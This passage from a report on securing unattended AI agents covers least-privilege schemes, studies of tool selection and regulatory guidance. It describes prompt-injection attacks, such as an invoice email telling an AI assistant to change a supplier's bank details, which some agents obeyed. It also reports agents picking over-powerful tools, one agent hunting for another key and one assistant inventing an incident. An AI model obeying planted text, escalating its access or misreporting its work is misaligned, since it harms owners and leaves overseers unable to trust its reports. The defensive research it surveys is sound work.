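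Sharma and colleagues' system has a similar weakness, because it asks the user what to do when it blocks a call. The 29 tasks that triggered a question were vague or pointed to instructions elsewhere, as in "read this file and do what it says". An OpenClaw heartbeat similarly points to instructions elsewhere when it tells the agent to work through a checklist. The system also relies on the user to review every task carefully before submitting it, and it keeps no permissions after the task ends. For a weekly job, somebody would have to resubmit the task every week or trust software to do it.

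Delay is probably a smaller problem for an agent that works at night, because it doesn't matter if an invoice reminder goes out a second later. Delay is also poorly tested, since neither Alhindi nor Noyan measured it. Sharma and colleagues report a cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, which each service involved incurs once.

### Showing the model how much privilege its tools carry

A company could also tell the model how powerful each tool is and hope that it chooses a weaker one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose putting a price on privilege. An agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. The price appears next to each tool:

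```
cost per minute = multiplier x total weight of borrowed permissions
multiplier      = 1 / (1 - share of a forbidden combination already present)
```

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. The multiplier is 1.5 with one part present and 3 with two. The system always refuses the third. Repeated requests also raise the price.

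In the paper's worked example, a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted text. Read access to the code uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute. Read and write access together use 12, because their weights add up to 4 and writing to a public project adds a second part of the combination. The agent reads first, requests write access once it understands the fault, and gives up both when it has finished. It uses 93 units and can write for six minutes. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units. In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code. The system blocks it from publishing the code, but the agent still gets read access to eight private projects, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out.

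This is a simulation with illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show that a real model would respond to prices. The same three authors and a colleague later tested part of the question with real models. Their paper, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), added privilege labels to a benchmark from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios offers six tools that can all do the job, three of which are more powerful than necessary. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error on the first call and works on the second. The model therefore never needs a more powerful tool, but nothing prevents it from using one.

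They tested eight models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which finished more scenarios safely than most and responded strongly to the changes.

| Information in the prompt | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privilege | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| A privilege label on each tool | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
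| An instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly made the model try the ordinary tools first, but it then used a powerful one when it could have retried an ordinary one. The instruction did more, perhaps because it told the model to retry. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

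Temporary errors made two smaller Qwen models much more likely to use a powerful tool. When all the tools worked first time, they used one in only 8% and 6% of scenarios. With the errors, they turned to one too early in 57% and 63%. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it hit a login problem and looked for another key. An agent that runs every half hour will meet many temporary errors, with nobody there to tell it to try again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without the instruction it finished only about 20% of scenarios, because it usually reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is safer when the agent runs overnight, but it leaves the work unfinished.

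*SudoBench* (2026) also found that information helps models refuse but doesn't make them reliable. It pairs each authorised request with an unauthorised one. In one group of tests, models given labels showing where each piece of text came from passed 91% of the cases they should have refused, but only 58% of those they should have carried out. Labels and instructions are easy to add and probably worthwhile. They can't replace a limit that the software enforces, because even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 39% of scenarios.

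### Agents without a role

Noyan's 600 tasks all come from employees in known departments. It excludes fully autonomous service agents because they have an identity but no job role to base a permission ceiling on. Many agents that start on a schedule or trigger are of this kind, so the most detailed test of narrowing doesn't directly apply to them.

In Noyan's experiment, the classifier removed 84.2% of the weighted permissions without the role ceiling and 84.4% with it. This small difference may understate how much the role matters, because the classifier also receives the department and was trained and tested on the same six departments. Noyan accepts that it may simply have learned what each department usually needs. The ceiling also limits the damage if someone fools the classifier. Without it, a misleading task description could in principle get the agent every permission that the combination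 rules allow.

Noyan suggests that a service agent should have its own ceiling, attached to its identity as a department's ceiling is attached to its staff. This seems sensible, but Noyan hasn't tested it, and somebody still has to decide what the ceiling should contain. They could base it on the agent's fixed purpose, the content of its trigger or its register entry.

The best evidence is on agents with a fixed purpose. Alhindi built a team of five agents for an accounts office and set each agent's permissions according to its job. The permissions couldn't change after the system started. One agent could read suppliers' email, another could approve payments and a third could make them. Alhindi then sent an email that appeared to come from a supplier, with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The note reached the co-ordinating agent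 in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed the details. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have.

Every agent in the team had narrow permissions and cleared a check for dangerous combinations, but the text they passed to one another caused the problem. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached an agent. This is the closest test to a scheduled agent with a fixed job, although it involves one team, one attack email and a user who starts each run. A schedule could send the same request, so having a user start each run may not matter much.

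A fixed purpose also makes missing access easier to fix. If the late-payments agent gets the same instruction every Monday, a RoBERTa classifier with fixed settings will make the same prediction each time, so the owner can correct it once. This doesn't help an agent that handles varied requests. If 50 requests came in overnight and Noyan's 23% applied to them, 11 or 12 would lack a permission they needed, with nobody there to grant it.

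A company could experiment to find the right permissions for an agent that repeats one job. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that runs a task with all the requested permissions, then runs it again from the same starting point with one removed. If the result still passes its tests, the agent probably didn't need that permission. Noyan proposes a trial in which the agent keeps all its permissions while the software logs each action that narrower permissions would have blocked. Both methods can miss permissions the agent rarely needs. For example, if an agent runs weekly and needs an extra permission only in the last week of each 13-week quarter, an eight-week trial that starts in a random week has a 38% chance (5 in 13) of missing it.

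Setting permissions from the content of a trigger is much riskier, because the sender might be an attacker. A classifier could read an incoming email or bug report and grant whatever access it seems to require. For example, a stranger could have posted an issue for Cline's agent that seemed to need shell access. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if somebody tampers with the task description, and leaves tests with hostile descriptions to future work. Using the content only to narrow permissions within a fixed limit would be safer. The type of event is more trustworthy than its text, because the owner can decide in advance what an event such as a new invoice should allow.

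A heartbeat's trigger gives almost no information about which permissions the agent will need. Noyan describes a related problem with open-ended work. An agent investigating an alert may at first need only the issue tracker, then need to read code, and later need to run some. The classifier receives only the opening request, so it must grant either too little access or all the access the agent might need. A company could give the heartbeat read-only permission and have it start a separate agent with a fixed purpose for each kind of work it finds. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

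A register entry could supply the missing task description and permission ceiling, since it records the agent's purpose and scope. Nobody appears to have tested this either. Noyan's 46 cases suggest that a scope written from policy alone would leave out permissions the agent needs, so owners should test the scope before enforcing it. A proper test would run agents on real schedules with their register entries as ceilings, include planted instructions and temporary errors, and allow no approvals until morning. It would report excess and missing access for each run, and any jobs still unfinished when staff arrived.

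## What security agencies, standards bodies and regulators ask for

Governments and standards bodies are giving advice on agents, but most of it is untested. Their documents are based on expert judgement, and some cite more evidence than others. Most are voluntary, though a few laws already apply to agents that work unattended.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance on agentic AI. Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

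| Risk group | Main concern | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, or a stolen identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Weak set-up, such as outdated permission checks | An attacker gets from a support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | Actions that nobody intended | A software-update agent also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
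| Structural | Faults that spread between connected agents | Agents keep replanning and handing work to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace to a cause | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one made the error |

In the procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through it. The attack takes longer to detect because the logs show a trusted agent at work. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Checking the agent's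 identity on every call wouldn't stop the attacker, because the identity is genuine. The organisation would also need a rule about the action itself, such as one that blocks any payment without a matching contract signed by a person.

The agencies warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an out-of-date approval. The risk grows the longer an agent runs. An agent that starts in January and stores the result of its permission check could still be using that result in April, a month after the organisation withdrew the permission. The agencies want a central service to approve or refuse every request, and agents to prove their identity again before each privileged call.

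The later chapters contain more than 100 recommended practices, several of which bear directly on agents that start by themselves.

The agencies recommend inventorying agents in a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to an approved role. They advise organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent or key it doesn't list. Refusing access would make registration hard to avoid only for agents with their own keys. A Copilot Studio agent that uses its maker's login would still get in, because the connected system identifies it as that employee.

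Credentials should expire when the job ends. An agent that needs extra rights for part of a job should lose them as soon as that part ends. An agent that passes its authority to another should set an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what. For a heartbeat agent, "the job" could mean one two-minute check or several months of checks. Having credentials expire after each check fits the agencies' purpose much better.

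The agencies ask organisations to record an agent's tool calls, memory use and permission changes, as well as its final output. They recommend comparing the agent's reports with independent logs, a check that might have exposed the "Hugging Face platform crisis" that Wu's assistant invented. They also say that agents shouldn't be able to alter their own logs, and that automatic monitoring should be able to pause agents because they can work faster than people can follow. The agencies concede that the logs can be very large and repetitive.

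Under the guidance, rollback means both keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that the organisation can return to one that behaved well, and making the agent's actions reversible. Restoring last week's version of the PocketOS agent wouldn't have recovered the database, and a database backup wouldn't remove an instruction planted in an agent's notes. An organisation therefore needs separate backups of its data, the agent's settings and the agent's memory, all out of the agent's reach.

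The agencies support this advice by citing security frameworks and other guidance. They cite no incidents or measurements, although the Replit and Cline failures were public by then. They may know of incidents that they can't publish. They also admit that current methods of evaluating agents can leave gaps that make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate the agents' security.

Outside evidence supports some of the recommendations better than others. Experiments such as Alhindi's support narrower permissions, and the Drift thefts are a good argument for credentials that expire. Much less evidence supports the advice to score agents on their reputation or have a second agent check each new task. The agencies don't rank their recommendations, so a small company that can manage only ten of them has to choose for itself. Permissions and credentials seem the best place to start.

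### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's work is narrower and at an earlier stage. In February, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. Their concept paper consists largely of questions, such as what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

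The project would cover agents inside organisations, where administrators can see both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a later phase. The planned result is a practice guide with working examples, built in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products. The guide could be more useful to administrators than another list of principles because it would show whether the standards work together.

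NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the programme entry for a November conference talk. The total indicates strong interest, but not how many respondents agreed with one another or sell identity products.

The August blog post by NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo draws on these comments and on other discussions with industry. They warn against five practices. One is relying too heavily on human approval, which people may start to give without looking. The other four concern credentials and access:

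- **Shared credentials.** The unclear record left when an agent uses a person's login is a particular problem for payments and health records. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.
- **Long-lived keys.** People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. Some organisations run agents that exist only briefly but give them credentials that last much longer.
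- **Broad access.** An agent may try many routes to its goal, faster than a person could. Even one with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, much as the PocketOS agent did.
- **Local user accounts.** An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account can do whatever the employee can. It is also hard to include in a central list of agents. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to everything else.

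The warning about local accounts applies to self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw. A sandbox restricts what such an agent can do to the computer, but the agent can still use a work mailbox that the employee has connected. The organisation has to limit that access separately.

The post gives no figures for how common these practices are and names no incidents. It reports what practitioners told NIST, so it is better evidence of their concerns than of how often things go wrong. But the incidents described earlier support several of the warnings.

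In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These appear to be the guidelines that the August post recommended in draft. The second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

The project has yet to produce a working example. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST responsible for it, has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it a "potential" project and gives its status as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI"). NCCoE hasn't decided whether a demonstration is the best approach. The project is voluntary, as the eventual guide would be unless a customer or regulator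 required organisations to follow it.

### Permissions for a task or for an agent

Booth and colleagues' question about whether agent identities should be fixed or temporary has drawn different answers. An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Permissions should change with the task, and the agent should need new authorisation for anything outside it. The group cites official frameworks and companies' descriptions of their own practice, which are better evidence that experts agree than that the method works.

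Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a common system across government that gives AI agents a lasting identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS likens the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa sees that identity as the basis for deciding what an agent may do. He said his office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn.

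The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can keep the same identity for years even if each set of permissions expires within minutes. The Singapore group also wants every agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier. Suppose the late-payments agent keeps one identity all year and receives a new token each Monday at seven that lets it search invoices and send email for half an hour. The logs show the same identity for all 52 runs, so someone can notice if the agent begins to offer discounts. Anyone who copies a token can use it for at most 30 minutes.

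A conflict arises if an organisation attaches permissions to an agent's lasting identity and leaves them there, because the agent then keeps every permission that any of its tasks has ever needed, as in the procurement scenario. Without lasting identities, however, each run would look like a new agent, and nobody could easily see a change from one week to the next.

Scheduled agents make the Singapore advice harder to follow, because software has to issue a token for each run while the owner is away. That software needs standing authority of its own, which would give attackers good reason to target it instead of the agents. This still seems an improvement, because a company can protect one issuing service more closely than 50 agents. The group also says organisations need a clear policy for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them, a category that includes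 every scheduled agent. The policy should say whether the agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need new approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does impose binding duties, but the strictest ones depend on what a system is for, not on whether it runs on a schedule. An agent that assesses whether people should get credit counts as high-risk, while one that only detects financial fraud does not. The late-payments agent probably isn't high-risk either, as long as it only sends reminders.

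The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops the system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use would probably have both sets of duties. Guda and colleagues set out the articles that matter most for agents. The right-hand column applies them to an invented agent that assesses credit applications overnight.

| Article | Duty | Overnight example |
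|---|---|---|
| 12 (provider) | Build in automatic logging | The system records each assessment and the steps that led to it |
| 14 (provider) | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, with stronger oversight for greater autonomy | A named employee can halt the agent during a run |
| 26(1) and (2) (deployer) | Follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | The overseer understands credit decisions and doesn't need a manager's permission to stop the agent |
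| 26(5) (deployer) | Monitor the system in operation | Someone reviews unusual results and checks that the agent is working as intended |
| 26(6) (deployer) | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | In March the company can still examine a decision from October |

None of these articles specifies how quickly a person must be able to intervene. A company might argue that a morning review is enough for an agent that only prepares recommendations. That argument would be much weaker for an agent that rejects applicants overnight, because under the Act, people should be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

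Six months of logs would cover the longest failure in Wu's study, which lasted 60 days. For an agent on a half-hourly heartbeat, the company would keep records of nearly 9,000 runs. It needs to keep logs longer for an agent that runs once a year, or it could delete the record of one run before the next begins.

Guda and colleagues go further and argue that a deployer breaches Article 26 if its agent can reach tools that the instructions for use don't cover, even if the agent never uses them. Their reading would make least privilege a legal duty. It is plausible, but no court has tested it because the Article 26 duties haven't taken effect.

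The duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In the meantime, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Guda and colleagues cite a 2023 EU court ruling that extends this restriction to a credit score when a lender relies heavily on it. An agent that scores applicants can therefore fall under the restriction even if another company makes the final decision.

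### What financial regulators require

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the main reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. The same duty applies when an unattended agent makes the decision. In May 2025, the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how the rule applies to AI, but the rule itself didn't change.

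This makes a successful attack harder to put right. If a planted instruction in an applicant's document changes an agent's decision, the lender might send a letter that wrongly gives income as the reason. According to Guda and colleagues, that letter could break the law even if the attack did no other harm. The lender therefore has to be able to reconstruct each decision, which none of the agent frameworks in Guda and colleagues' deployment could do without extra work. When several agents contribute to a decision, the logs need to include the messages between them as well as the model calls, to show which agent supplied which factor.

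FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, treated AI agents as a separate subject for the first time in its 2026 oversight report. Guda and colleagues quote the report as telling firms to consider guardrails that restrict what agents can do, and as holding firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. A broker would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody was responsible because the agent started by itself. Such a report is weaker than a rule, but it indicates what examiners are likely to ask about.

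In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators revised their main guidance on managing the risks of models, but left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to manage the risks of these systems under their general procedures. They have no specific standard to follow, so a bank could have more detailed guidance for a simple statistical model than for an agent that runs every night.

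### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Organisations already use agents for work that few people would call low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Guda and colleagues' agents help decide who gets a credit product, usually without a human reviewer. Booth and colleagues' possible test cases include agents that take security actions and agents that deploy software. They acknowledge that the security agents carry higher risk because the data is sensitive. One part of the US government may therefore show organisations how to use agents for higher-risk work, which two others, the cyber security agency CISA and the National Security Agency, have advised them to avoid.

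The best argument for the advice is that nobody can yet show that an agent is safe enough for serious work. In the experiments described earlier, narrower permissions stopped most attacks but not all, and monitoring and approval can fail too. Such failures matter much less if the agent can do only minor harm. The agencies call for this caution only until security practices, evaluations and standards mature. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access in stages.

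One objection to a strict ban is that the alternative to an agent may also be poor. Before Guda and colleagues introduced their agent, reviewers' notes sometimes didn't explain why someone was rejected. The new system left a better record and was much faster, though a faster decision isn't necessarily more accurate. A strict ban could also lead people to hide their agents, as slow approval already seems to do in some of the organisations that AWS interviewed.

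The advice is also hard to apply, because the agencies don't give a test for "low-risk". They recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including approval by both several agents and a person, but an organisation that followed the advice strictly would never need these controls. The agencies may expect many organisations to go further than they recommend.

A bigger difficulty is that an agent with a low-risk task can have high-risk access. Cline's bug sorting and the PocketOS agent's routine task might both have passed as low-risk, but the harm came from what the agents could reach.

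The advice would work better if organisations applied it to an agent's access as well as its task. The late-payments agent could run unattended if it can only read overdue invoices and send approved wording to the address on each one. If its account can also change customers' bank details, it shouldn't run unattended until someone removes that permission, even if the reminders are harmless.
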